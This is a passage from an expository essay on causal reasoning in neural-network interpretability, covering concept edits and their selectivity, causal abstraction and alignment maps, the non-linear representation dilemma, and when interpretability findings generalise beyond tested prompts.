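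Once we have chosen the activations that make up a concept, the concept's value is just a calculation from them, as total cholesterol is a calculation from HDL and LDL. If that value is a − b, where a and b are activations, no edit can change it without changing a or b.

Philosophers of science call the relation between a whole and its parts "constitution". Baumgartner and Casini (2025) distinguish it from causation in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*. A whole and its parts overlap in space and time and depend on each other, whereas a cause and its effect don't overlap, and the effect depends on the cause but not the reverse.

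In 2007 the philosopher Carl Craver proposed a test, intended mainly for neuroscience, for whether a part's activity helps constitute a phenomenon. It does if intervening on the part changes the phenomenon and intervening on the phenomenon changes the part. Craver required these interventions to meet Woodward's conditions, one of which is that an intervention on X may affect Y only through X.

Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter objected in 2016 that nobody can intervene on a whole in this way. Any change to a whole comes with a change to at least one of its parts. If the whole is something more than its parts, and if constitution isn't causation, then the intervention must reach the parts by a route that doesn't go through the whole. Philosophers call such an intervention fat-handed because, like a thick hand, it can't touch one thing without touching another.

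The same objection applies to concepts in networks. An edit that makes the subject "plural" changes activations, and those activations affect the verb. Under Woodward's original conditions, such an experiment can't show that the concept affects the verb, because the edit can also affect the verb through the activations.

### The interventionist reply

Woodward replied that his conditions were meant for variables that someone could, at least in principle, set independently. We can reasonably require that a blood-pressure drug not thin the blood, because either effect can occur without the other, but it makes no sense to require that total cholesterol change while HDL and LDL stay fixed. He therefore amended the definition so that an intervention on a whole may also change its parts. The intervention still may not affect the outcome through a route that involves neither the whole nor its parts.

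Critics answer that, under the amended definition, an experiment can't show whether the whole has an effect or only its parts do, since both views predict the same results. That is true, but it matters little for a network. If the concept is a − b and the output is y = 3(a − b), then once we know a − b, the separate values of a and b add no information about y, which Woodward calls conditional irrelevance. Saying that the concept causes the output then gives correct predictions for every edit, whatever we think about wholes and parts. If the output is instead y = a + b, the same claim gives wrong predictions, which an experiment can expose. The useful test is therefore to change the concept in several ways and see whether the effect stays the same.

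Craver and his colleagues offered another reply in 2021. They redefined a phenomenon as a link between an input and an output, and its constituents as whatever lies causally between the two. To show that an activity is a constituent, they consider it sufficient to meet four conditions:

1. Blocking the activity while supplying the input changes or prevents the output.
2. Stimulating the activity produces the output.
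3. The activity occurs when the input produces the output.
4. The experiments that block or stimulate the activity use levels that overlap with those seen in ordinary operation.

These conditions closely resemble good practice in activation patching. The first two roughly match noising and denoising, and the fourth requires staying near the natural range.

Baumgartner and Casini object that this makes constitution a kind of causation and doesn't show which things are not constituents. The first objection matters little to interpretability researchers, who want to know which activations lie causally between the prompt and the output, but the second is more serious. Craver and his colleagues accept that some constituents fail the test, such as a kidney whose removal the other kidney compensates for. A concept that a network encodes twice could fail for the same reason.

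### Completeness and selectivity

Changing a concept requires changing the activations that make it up, but it might be possible to do so without changing other concepts. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies et al., 2024) measured how well common editing methods achieve this.

The experiment used sentences from Wikipedia in which BERT had to fill in a verb, as in "the boy with the keys [blank] the door". The target concept was the grammatical number of the subject, "boy". The other concept, which the edit was supposed to leave unchanged, was the number of the noun just before the verb, "keys". New probes, trained on sentences not used to design the edits, then measured both concepts in the edited activations.

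Completeness measures how fully an edit changes the target concept:

completeness = 1 − distance between the probe's probabilities and the intended ones

The distance is total variation, which for two possible values is the difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to either value. If the edit is supposed to make the subject plural and the probe then gives "plural" a probability of 0.9, completeness is 0.9. If the edit is supposed to remove grammatical number, the intended probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5, and the distance is doubled so that scores can still run from 0 to 1.

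Selectivity measures how little the edit changes the other concept:

selectivity = 1 − (distance between the probe's probabilities before and after) / (largest possible distance)

If the probability that "keys" is plural falls from 0.7 to 0.5, the distance is 0.2. The largest possible distance is 0.7, so selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.7, or about 0.71. Selectivity here is a property of an edit, unlike Hewitt and Liang's selectivity, which is a property of a probe.

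Canby and colleagues defined reliability as the harmonic mean of the two scores, which is low if either score is low. The table shows the results for BERT's last layer, with each method at the strength that maximised its reliability.

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Moves activations to the other side of linear probes' boundaries | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
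| FGSM | Nudges activations until a nonlinear probe changes its answer | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | As FGSM, with a different search | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | As FGSM, with a different search | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Removes the directions that linear probes use | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removes a small set of directions chosen to defeat linear probes | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

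Stronger edits were generally more complete but less selective, and no method scored well on both measures in every layer. The nonlinear methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. This suggests that BERT may encode grammatical number less linearly in its earlier layers.

The low scores for INLP affect how we interpret amnesic probing, which relies on this kind of removal. AlterRep used the same classifiers as INLP, yet its completeness was three times as high. Canby and colleagues suggest that the problem is removal itself. English has no version of "the boy with the keys" in which "boy" is neither singular nor plural, so the probes were never trained on activations that don't encode grammatical number. A low score may therefore mean that the activations still encode number, or only that the probe is unreliable on activations unlike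 those it was trained on.

Both measures also depend on probes, so an edit might score as perfectly complete even if it changes only what the probe detects and the network still uses another copy of the concept. A selectivity score covers only the concepts that researchers tested, and here they tested only one.

### Editing without a probe

An edit doesn't have to start from a probe. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, compute it while the model is running, from the model's own logits. To make a singular subject "plural", they change the activations in the direction that most increases this difference:

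margin = logit of "are" − logit of "is"

Subtracting the second logit matters because an edit that raises the logit of "are" can raise that of "is" even more. Suppose two activations feed the logits, with weights (1, 1) for "are" and (2, 1) for "is". Raising both activations by 1 raises the logit of "are" by 2 and that of "is" by 3, so the margin falls.

Khorasani and colleagues tested the method with the measures that Canby and colleagues introduced. On sentences from the same Wikipedia collection, it had a reliability of 0.87 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 0.77 for AlterRep. In the much smaller Pythia-70M, it scored 0.89, and no other method scored above 0.61. But on one task about how a sentence leaves a gap for a moved phrase, it scored only 0.63 in Llama, while FGSM scored 0.96.

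Some of the scores are less informative than they look. On one task, all four methods had a selectivity of exactly 1 in both models. The other concept in that task was the type of preposition near the verb, and if the sentences contained no such preposition, no edit could have changed it.

This method also can't show whether the model uses grammatical number. It selects edits that change the verb, so the change is no evidence about what normally controls the verb. The probes separately measure whether the subject's number changes along with the verb. But most of the tests were on the last layer, just before the model computes its logits, where a probe may only be detecting the verb that the model is about to write.

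### Changing one concept also changes others

Mueller and colleagues tested more concepts at once. They generated sentences with known labels for voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (three values) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They then trained several kinds of SAE on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

In the recorded activations, most features predicted only one concept, and simple probes could recover every concept from the features. The main shortcoming was that each concept was spread over many features. Mueller and colleagues therefore expected that an edit would sometimes affect its target too little, but would not affect anything else much.

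For each concept value, they took the SAE feature most strongly correlated with it, set that feature to five times its largest value in training, and used a probe on the final layer to measure every concept. The edits usually changed the intended concept, but often changed several others too. Their selectivity score is a ratio:

selectivity = size of the change in the target / summed sizes of the changes in other concepts

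The average score was below 1 in every setting, ranging from 0.25 to 0.84, so the side effects added together were typically larger than the intended effect. However, the sum covers seven to nine values of the other concepts, so each side effect could still be smaller than the intended one. A few features scored above 1.

The side effects weren't caused by interactions between features. When the researchers raised two features together, the combined effect almost exactly equalled the sum of their separate effects. In an invented example, one feature raises the positive sentiment score by 4 and the science score by 2, and another raises them by 1 and 5. Together they raise the scores by 5 and 7. The effects add up exactly, but each feature still changes both concepts. So showing that two features don't interact doesn't show that they control separate concepts.

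These results are hard to interpret for two reasons. First, an edit to five times the largest recorded value puts the feature far outside its natural range. Second, side effects on the final layer may be genuine consequences of changing the concept. A drug that lowers blood pressure also prevents strokes, and we don't count this against the drug as an intervention on blood pressure. If a network uses sentiment to help infer the domain, a perfect edit to sentiment should also change the domain it infers. Canby and colleagues avoided this second problem by measuring both concepts at the place they had edited, before later layers processed the edit.

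### Making features nearly orthogonal

Some side effects of changing one feature come from the angles between feature directions. An SAE usually has far more features than the residual stream has dimensions, so these directions can't all be at right angles to each other. For instance, three directions spaced evenly around a circle are 120 degrees apart, so moving the activations one unit along any of them also moves them half a unit backwards along each of the other two.

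Miller and colleagues tried to reduce this overlap in Gemma 2 2B, using an SAE with 65,536 features in the middle of the model. The stream there has 2,304 dimensions, and a mathematical limit known as the Welch bound implies that the typical overlap between two features can't be much below 0.02, where 1 would mean identical directions. Trained SAEs have more overlap than necessary. The researchers therefore added a penalty to the SAE's training:

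penalty = λ × sum of the squared overlaps between pairs of features

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. They then froze the feature directions, made all information pass through the SAE, and trained the language model to adapt to this constraint.

To test the result, they found 12 features for male first names and used 30 maths problems about men. In each problem, they replaced the feature for the man's name with the feature for one of the other 11 names, giving 3,960 cases. A clean edit should change the name without affecting the arithmetic. With the strongest penalty, the new name appeared in the answer 74.9% of the time, compared with 62.2% without the penalty. The model solved the problems about equally well with and without the penalty.

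Other measures improved much less. The share of the original answer's tokens that survived in the same order rose from 76.3% to 77.3% with the strongest penalty, and fell with the two weaker ones. The researchers also acknowledge that the test was easy in one respect, since a man's name doesn't affect how many pages he writes and there was no reason for the edit to affect the arithmetic. And because they retrained the model around the SAE, the experiment shows that a model can learn to keep concepts more separate, not that the concepts were already separate in the original model.

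### Adjusting for topics that occur together with a behaviour

Concepts that occur together in prompts can also mislead researchers looking for the components that cause a behaviour. For example, conversations about politics may contain more toxic language than others, so a component that responds to politics may appear to produce toxicity.

Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues (2024), in *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations*, tried to correct for the influence of a prompt's topic. They had two language models complete prompts from a toxicity dataset, used GPT-4 to label the completions as toxic or not, and sorted the prompts into three groups by topic. They then weighted the prompts so that topic was no longer related to the prompts' other features, and estimated how much of the effect on toxicity passed through each MLP layer. After this adjustment, the effect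 appeared to be spread over more layers.

The method never edits the layers, so it has to estimate effects from recordings. It assumes that, for a given topic and activation, any prompt could have occurred. This assumption can fail because the prompt fully determines the activations. Fotouhi and colleagues tried to lessen the problem by compressing the activations and the prompts to 25 numbers each, which makes it more likely that different prompts produce similar activations.

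The share of toxic answers also differed little between topic groups, ranging from 6.6% to 8.7% in one model and from 4.8% to 5.9% in the other. These small differences make it doubtful that topic explains the whole change in the results. The researchers call their experiments preliminary and had not yet checked whether switching off the layers they identified reduces toxicity.

Their criticism of activation patching, that existing methods ignore topic as a confounder, also seems too strong. Most patching studies compare patched and unpatched runs on the same prompt, so the topic of that prompt cancels out. Topic can still affect the result if the replacement activation comes from a prompt on another topic, because the patch then changes the topic along with the toxicity. Taking the activation from a prompt on the same topic avoids this, at least for topics the researcher has thought of.

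## Does a simpler causal model that fits the network describe its real causes?

Explaining a network usually takes several concepts and a rule for combining them. A network that chooses between "is" and "are" might find the subject, determine whether it is singular or plural, and then pick the verb. We could write these steps as structural equations in a causal model far smaller than the network, but would then need to check whether the network works that way.

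We already have the network's own equations. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) points out that we lack a short account in terms people understand, and a way to tell whether such an account is faithful to the network. The paper calls the short account the high-level model and the network the low-level model. The high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network if intervening on any of the high-level model's variables gives the same result as intervening on the matching activations in the network.

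### Swapping a partial sum

The Stanford AI Lab introduces the idea with a network that adds three numbers without error. Suppose we think it adds the first two numbers before it adds the third:

S = x1 + x2

w = x3

output = S + w

Checking that the network turns [1, 3, 5] into 9 and [4, 5, 6] into 15 doesn't test this, because a network that added the numbers in another order would give the same answers. An interchange intervention does test it:

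1. Run the high-level model on [1, 3, 5], the base input. S is 4 and the output is 9.
2. Run it on [4, 5, 6], the source input. S is 9 and the output is 15.
3. Run it on the base input again, but set S to 9. The output is now 9 + 5 = 14.
4. Run the network on both inputs and record the activations that we think hold S.
5. Run the network on [1, 3, 5] again, overwriting those activations with their values from [4, 5, 6].

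If we are right about the network, it will output 14. If the activations hold only x1, it will output 4 + 3 + 5 = 12.

The last step is ordinary activation patching, but the high-level model predicts the exact output, whereas mediation analysis measures how much a patch changes it.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such swaps, across many input pairs, in which the network gives the output the high-level model predicts. A network can do its task perfectly and still score badly, because it may reach the right answers through steps that differ from the high-level model's.

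### How DAS finds the matching activations

The partial sum may not have a unit of its own. Suppose that two units, a and b, each hold a mixture of S and w:

a = 0.8S + 0.6w

b = −0.6S + 0.8w

output = 1.4a + 0.2b

This network also adds correctly, but swapping either unit alone gives the wrong answer.

| Run | a | b | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 3, 5] | 6.2 | 1.6 | 9 |
| [4, 5, 6] | 10.8 | −0.6 | 15 |
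| [1, 3, 5] with a swapped | 10.8 | 1.6 | 15.44 |
| [1, 3, 5] with b swapped | 6.2 | −0.6 | 8.56 |
| [1, 3, 5] with 0.8a − 0.6b swapped | 10.2 | −1.4 | 14 |

0.8a − 0.6b always equals S, and 0.6a + 0.8b always equals w. To swap S alone, we change S from 4 to 9, keep w at 5, and solve for the new a and b.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such combinations by training. The researcher chooses a high-level model, a layer, and how many coordinates each high-level variable gets. A reversible alignment map then rewrites the layer's activations as the same number of new coordinates. The map is usually an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects the activations without stretching them.

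For each training pair, DAS converts the base and source activations into the new coordinates, copies the chosen coordinates from source to base, converts the result back, and runs the rest of the network. It then compares the output with the high-level model's prediction and adjusts the map, but not the network's weights, to reduce the difference. Liu and Chen found that the trained swap may work through a pathway the network doesn't normally use.

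### Any network can match any algorithm

Causal abstraction doesn't require the alignment map to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be as complicated as we like. They proved that a network then matches every algorithm for its task, where an algorithm is a high-level model that gives the right answers. The proof needs five assumptions:

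1. We could list the possible inputs one by one, even if the list never ended. This is true of texts.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some activations that would produce it.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one coordinate in each layer left over.
5. The network does the task correctly.

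The two-unit adder breaks the second assumption, because [1, 3, 5] and [2, 2, 5] both give S = 4 and w = 5. No map can recover x1 from these units, so none can match them to an algorithm that needs x1 at that point. Transformers seem to lose much less information. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights satisfies the assumption with probability 1, if we ignore rounding.

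To illustrate the proof, suppose there are 1,000 prompts and the algorithm has one internal variable. Every prompt produces different activations, so a map can give each prompt two coordinates, each of which identifies it. Prompt 7 becomes (7, 7) and prompt 12 becomes (12, 12). The first coordinate stands for the algorithm's variable, and the second is left over.

Swapping the variable from prompt 12 into prompt 7 gives (12, 7). No prompt produces this pair without a swap, so we can choose which activations the map converts it back into. The pair identifies both prompts, so we can work out what the algorithm would answer after the swap and choose activations that make the network give that answer. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. Doing this for all 999,000 mixed pairs produces a map with perfect interchange intervention accuracy. The same method works for an infinite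 list of prompts, because there are always more real numbers than prompts.

In this construction, the map carries out the algorithm. The network only has to produce different activations for different prompts and be able to output each answer, so passing the test is no evidence of how it computes. The proof needs the fifth assumption only for runs without a swap, where converting the activations and then converting them back changes nothing. A network that couldn't do the task might therefore still pass a test that uses only swaps.

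### Untrained networks that pass

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained non-linear maps, built from small reversible neural networks, and compared them with the usual linear ones.

One experiment studied indirect object identification in four Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm's one variable recorded whether the names appeared in the order ABAB or ABBA. In "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the order is ABBA, so the algorithm answers with the first name.

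Only two of the four models, the larger ones, learned the task. But all four reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% with non-linear maps before training, when their weights were still random. The two smaller models scored lower after training, perhaps because their activations had become too similar for the map to separate.

The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. The most complex map scored nearly 100% at every stage, including before training began. Linear maps came close to 100% only in the fully trained model.

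Another experiment used a small network with three hidden layers, which took four lists of numbers and had to decide whether the first two matched if and only if the last two did. With linear maps, the scores for algorithms that compare the lists in pairs were much lower in the third layer, but with non-linear maps they were nearly perfect in every layer. So a researcher's conclusion about where the network stores a comparison may depend on the kind of map. With the most complex maps, even the untrained network scored over 80% in its first layer, compared with 50% for guessing.

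One algorithm, whose variable was a copy of the first list, scored about 50% with every map. The information still seemed to be present, since no two of 1.28 million random inputs had the same activations. A non-linear map trained on 1,000 examples scored over 99% on those examples, but one trained on 1.28 million scored no more than 55% even on its training data. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the map was too small to represent the complicated function that the proof describes. The theorem therefore doesn't mean that researchers will find a match for every algorithm they try.

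### A network whose algorithm is known

We might not worry much about untrained networks, because nobody needs to explain them. Another experiment in the same paper is more damaging, because the researchers had trained the network to use a particular algorithm.

The task involved three comparisons, A, B and C, each true or false. The right answer was "yes" if B was true and at least one of the others was too. Two algorithms give this answer:

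And-Or-And: (A and B) or (B and C)

And-Or: B and (A or C)

And-Or-And has "A and B" and "B and C" as its internal variables, while And-Or has "B" and "A or C". The researchers used a training method that performs interchange interventions while the network learns, so that chosen units come to act as one algorithm's variables. They then froze the network and tested it for both algorithms. The table gives the scores in the layer they trained this way. A swap that never affected the answer would score about 0.5.

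| Trained to use | Tested for | Linear map | Non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| And-Or-And | And-Or-And | About 1 | About 1 |
| And-Or-And | And-Or | About 0.75 | Almost as high as for And-Or-And |
| And-Or | And-Or | About 1 | About 1 |
| And-Or | And-Or-And | About 0.65 | About 1 |

Linear maps identified the right algorithm both times, while non-linear maps hardly distinguished between the two.

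If the layer held only the two variables of And-Or-And, no map could match it to And-Or. When A and C are both false, "A and B" and "B and C" are false whether or not B is true. And-Or predicts that making "A or C" true will then change the answer to "yes" only if B is true. The two variables have the same values in both cases, so they can't lead to different answers. But a real layer also contains other information about its input, and a flexible map can use this to recover B even if the network doesn't use it.

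### Restricting the map to linear functions

The simplest reply is to allow only linear maps. This assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks store each variable in its own set of directions. The And-Or experiment supports the restriction, and so does the finding that linear scores rose with the language model's skill. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the hypothesis because of the second result, but admit they can't formally justify the inference.

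Some evidence suggests that networks don't store every variable linearly. Researchers have found the days of the week arranged in a circle inside language models, and numbers arranged along a helix. The circle isn't a decisive counterexample, because a linear map can swap the day by swapping the whole plane that contains the circle. Other researchers have found that recurrent networks store sequences nonlinearly. A linear test can miss a variable stored this way, so a low score may mean either that the variable is absent or that the map is too simple.

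Linear maps can also find variables that the network doesn't use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model in which one direction controls whether the next verb is singular or plural, and an extra unit records the subject's gender but connects to nothing. Gender doesn't affect the verb in English, but a linear map can combine the direction and the unit so that gender seems to affect it.

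For example, suppose n is −1 for a singular subject and 1 for a plural one, and the model writes "are" if n is above 0 and "is" otherwise. Suppose also that the unconnected unit g is −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman". The sum g + n is then −3 for the "man" prompt and 1 for the "woman" prompt. Replacing the "man" prompt's sum with the "woman" prompt's, while keeping its difference g − n at −1, gives g = 0 and n = 1, so the model writes "are". Swapping in the other direction gives n = −3, so the model writes "is".

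A false algorithm in which women take plural verbs predicts exactly these results, so a test that swapped only between "man" and "woman" would give it a perfect score. Swapping between two "woman" prompts would expose the error, because the model would still write "is".

Unlike in the earlier example of a dormant path, the model normally uses the direction that changes the verb. *Parasite Features* reports such false variables in two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. It concludes that a faithful variable must pass the interventional test, but that passing doesn't show a variable is faithful.

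### Penalising complexity and testing new cases

A second reply is to allow non-linear maps but prefer simpler ones. This assumes that a network encodes the variables it uses more simply than those it doesn't. The Pythia experiments offer some support. As training of the largest model progressed, simpler non-linear maps became good enough, until even a single-layer map matched the algorithm perfectly.

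It is hard to decide how much accuracy to give up for a simpler map. If a linear map scores 90% and a complex one scores 100%, the theory gives no basis for deciding which to believe. Researchers had the same argument about probes and never agreed on a solution. Some used checks like Hewitt and Liang's, and others measured accuracy at each level of complexity.

A third reply is to require that the map also work on new inputs. This assumes that the network encodes a variable the same way for those inputs as for the ones used to learn the map. The map in the proof is a kind of lookup table, and the proof doesn't guarantee that a map learned from some prompts will work for others. When Sutter and colleagues tested the 410-million-parameter model on names that hadn't appeared in the map's training data, they could no longer match the untrained model to the algorithm, even with complex maps. The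 trained model still scored 100% with a non-linear map and fairly high with a linear one.

Testing on new cases seems the most promising reply, because it separated the trained model from the untrained one without restricting the form of the map. But the new cases have to differ from the old ones in a way that matters. In the original test, the sentences were new but the names were familiar, and the untrained models passed. The And-Or scores also came from swaps that weren't in the training data, yet the non-linear maps still matched the wrong algorithm.

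### When several algorithms fit the same network

The theorem depends on unlimited maps, but researchers also face the more general problem of identifiability, which is whether the evidence can single out one explanation. According to Sutter and colleagues, Maxime Méloux and others showed in 2025 that several algorithms can match one network, and that one algorithm can match several parts of a network. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) adds that more than one alignment map may connect a given network to a given high-level model, and that circuits aren't unique either.

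One view is that this shows the tests are weak, because a test that rival hypotheses all pass can't tell us which one is true. This criticism has a long history in the philosophy of mind. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) recount it in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. On early accounts, a physical system carries out a computation if we can map its states onto the computation's states so that each step matches. Critics objected that if we can choose any mapping, even a rock could count as running almost any program.

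The philosopher David Chalmers replied that the causal relations between the system's parts must match, as well as the sequence of states. Causal abstraction makes this requirement precise by comparing the results of interventions. The theorem about unlimited maps in effect revives the old objection, because it shows that even this stricter requirement is too easy to meet when any mapping is allowed.

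### Several true descriptions of one system

The other view is that a system can have several true causal descriptions, some of which differ only in how much detail they give. In the task with four lists, one algorithm has separate variables for whether the first two lists match and whether the last two do. Another keeps only the first variable and does the rest in a single step. A network that follows the first algorithm also fits the second.

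Descriptions can also divide up the same system differently. Geiger, Harding and Icard give an example with four inputs, each 0 or 1. Let same(p, q) be 1 if p and q are equal and 0 otherwise. The first description is

B1 = same(A1, A2)

B2 = same(A3, A4)

C = same(B1, B2)

and the second is

D1 = same(A1, A2)

D2 = same(same(A1, A2), same(A3, A4))

C = D2

For the inputs 1, 1, 0, 1, B1 and D1 are 1, B2 and D2 are 0, and the output C is 0. Setting B1 to 0 changes C to 1, but setting D1 to 0 instead leaves C at 0. The descriptions seem to conflict on whether the first comparison affects the output.

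The two descriptions hold different variables fixed. Setting B1 leaves B2 unchanged, while setting D1 leaves D2 unchanged. The rule B2 = same(D1, D2) translates between them. Setting B1 to 0 without changing B2 then means setting D1 to 0 and D2 to 1, and C becomes 1 in both descriptions. The descriptions agree about every experiment once we specify exactly what it changes. As in Janzing and Garrido Mejia's example of savings and current accounts, the causal order depends on which actions we treat as basic.

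For single units, the program gives us a reason to prefer one description. If the program computes D2 directly from the inputs and computes the output only from D2, overwriting a unit intervenes on the second description's variables. The program gives less guidance about concepts in the residual stream, because later components read combinations of the stream's numbers.

This view explains why many cases of non-uniqueness are harmless, but it doesn't justify the match with the wrong algorithm in the And-Or experiment. We can't translate the variables of And-Or-And into those of And-Or, because when both And-Or-And variables are false, B may be true or false. Neither algorithm is just a less detailed version of the other. The non-linear map correctly described the results of the swaps made with it, but that doesn't mean the network used "A or C" to reach its answers.

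Anyone who accepts several descriptions as true still needs a way to exclude the uninformative ones. Geiger and colleagues recognise that looser mapping rules may lead researchers to attribute too many representations to a system. They propose studying this problem alongside generalisation and prediction. That approach would favour a description that also predicts how the network responds to inputs and edits that weren't used to fit the description.

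## When does a causal finding hold beyond the inputs tested?

Researchers test a network on one set of prompts and usually want to draw conclusions about others. Economists face a similar problem when a government plans an untried policy, because all their data come from the old one. Their main criterion is invariance, which means that a relation between X and Y is causal, or at least useful for policy, only if it stays the same when the process that generates X changes. Hoover associates this idea with the Cowles Commission, and his own test by separate changes uses it to find the direction of causation. In a network the direction is already known, so the criterion is more useful for judging how far a measured effect extends to other prompts.

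### The Lucas critique

The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that the statistical models governments relied on could not reliably predict the effects of a new policy. The models' coefficients depended partly on what people expected the government to do, and a new policy would change those expectations and therefore the coefficients.

In a made-up economy, output rises only when the money supply grows faster than people expect:

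output = 100 + 2 × (money growth − expected growth) + noise

Suppose the central bank keeps money growth at 3% on average, with random variation from year to year, and people expect 3%. The equation then becomes

output = 94 + 2 × money growth + noise

An economist who fits a line to many years of data will find this second equation. It suggests that raising average money growth to 5% would raise average output from 100 to 104. But people would come to expect 5%, which would change the line to output = 90 + 2 × money growth and leave average output at 100.

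### Weak, strong and super exogeneity

In 1983, Robert Engle, David Hendry and Jean-François Richard distinguished three kinds of exogeneity. Each kind describes a variable relative to particular parameters, here the intercept and slope of the fitted line, so none simply means that the variable comes from outside the system.

X is weakly exogenous if we can estimate the parameters from how Y depends on X, and would learn nothing more about them by studying how X arises. Money growth meets this condition under the old policy, as long as the economist doesn't already know that normal output is 100. Without that knowledge, any intercept is compatible with any average rate of money growth, so studying the central bank's behaviour wouldn't improve the estimates of the intercept (94) and slope (2).

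Strong exogeneity also requires that past values of Y don't help predict X, meaning Y doesn't Granger-cause X. This matters for forecasts several years ahead. If the bank increases money growth after a year of low output, a forecaster can't take future money growth as given while predicting output.

Super exogeneity is weak exogeneity plus invariance, which means that the parameters stay the same when the process that generates X changes. Money growth fails this condition because the intercept falls from 94 to 90 when the bank changes its policy. The economist's line therefore fits the data from the old policy but predicts poorly under the new one. However, the slope is 2 under both policies, so a one-year surprise has the same effect under either. Invariance can therefore hold for one parameter and fail for another.

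How often the Lucas critique matters in practice is an empirical question. Hoover reports that in 1992 Carlo Favero and David Hendry found evidence against the critique in cases where the process behind one variable had changed abruptly but another variable's relation to that variable had not.

LeRoy complains that the meaning of invariance "was never made clear despite much discussion". He models every intervention as a change in an exogenous variable, so invariance can fail only if someone treated a variable as a constant. In the example, the constant 94 is really 100 − 2 × expected growth, and an equation that includes expected growth holds under both policies. LeRoy concludes that the topic needs little discussion, since economists already know that a misspecified model gives wrong answers.

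This is a fair diagnosis of what went wrong, but the economist in the example didn't know that 94 hid a variable. One of the few ways to find out is to check whether a supposed constant changes when circumstances do.

### Fixed weights, changing averages

A trained network's own equations easily meet the criterion. The weights stay the same whichever prompts a researcher chooses, and units don't adjust in advance of an edit the way people adjust to a policy they expect. But researchers usually report averages rather than these equations. An average, such as the mean effect of a head over 1,000 prompts, depends on the choice of prompts, as the average effect of an input did in the XOR network.

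Suppose that a head in a language model copies the grammatical number of the noun nearest the verb. In "The keys to the cabinets", this noun has the same number as the subject, and the head raises the logit of the right verb by 1 relative to the wrong one. In "The keys to the cabinet", the numbers differ, and the head lowers the right verb's relative logit by 2. If the nouns match in 80% of the prompts, the head's average effect is

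0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4

If they match in only half of the prompts, the average is

0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5

Both researchers would have measured correctly, but one would report that the head helps the model choose the right verb, and the other that it makes that choice less accurate.

Testing more prompts of the same kind wouldn't reveal the disagreement. In the first set, the effect has a standard deviation of 1.2, so a random sample of 1,000 prompts gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.33 to 0.47. A million prompts would give a much narrower interval around 0.4, but it would still measure only sampling error, not how the effect changes with the kind of prompt.

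LeRoy's diagnosis applies here too, because the average effect varies with the share of prompts in which the nouns match, even though it looks like a constant. A researcher who reports the two effects separately can calculate the average for any other mixture. For example, if the nouns match in 30% of prompts, the average is 0.3 − 1.4 = −1.1.

In causal inference, transportability is the question of when an effect found in one setting applies in another. Joshi and colleagues observe that interpretability researchers have largely not adopted causal inference tools for answering it. The calculation above works only if matching nouns are the only thing that changes the head's effect. If the head also behaves differently in questions, we need to split the prompts by that difference too, and nobody has a complete list of the differences that matter.

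### What a causal claim should specify

In their February 2026 paper, Joshi and colleagues propose that researchers specify, for every claim, the exact quantity they are trying to measure (the estimand), the interventions the claim covers, and the rival hypotheses the evidence can't distinguish (the equivalence class).

"This head encodes the subject's number" specifies none of these. Suppose the evidence comes from sentences in which both nouns are singular or both are plural. A fuller claim would be:

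- **Quantity:** the average change in the right verb's logit relative to the wrong verb's, over 1,000 sentences built from a stated template.
- **Interventions:** replacing the head's output at the last token with its output on the same sentence with the number of both nouns switched.
- **Alternatives not ruled out:** the head may carry the number of the nearest noun and not of the subject, and other heads may do the same job.

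Joshi and colleagues compare this situation to having two iron filings that look and weigh the same, although only one is magnetised. We need a magnet to tell them apart. Sentences with mismatched nouns would serve as the magnet here, because the hypotheses about the subject and the nearest noun make different predictions for them. The researcher can therefore use the third item on the list to choose which prompts to try next.

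Joshi and colleagues list methods that worked in the original tests but failed elsewhere. Some edits to a model's stored facts stopped working when someone reworded the question, and some probes failed on new kinds of text. They think their framework can help predict which changes of input will cause such failures, but they leave testing predictions made in advance to future work.

A pilot study of published claims found that 53.5% could be read too strongly, or 47% if we excuse common phrases such as "the circuit". The share was almost the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so lack of space doesn't explain it. A language model produced the initial ratings, and when seven models rated the strength of the claims, they agreed only moderately (0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

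Some researchers doubt that such precision is necessary. Neel Nanda and others argued in December 2025 that interpretability researchers should choose practical test tasks and judge methods by their performance on them. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task supports a conclusion about the real goal only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test but fail later. Their reply is sound, but their proposal doesn't extend a finding to new prompts either. It states more exactly which prompts the finding covers, and researchers still have to test it on others.

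### Faithfulness scores and the method of removal

The choice of intervention matters as much as the choice of prompts. Researchers measure a circuit's faithfulness by removing everything outside it and checking how much of the behaviour remains, but they can do the removal in several ways.

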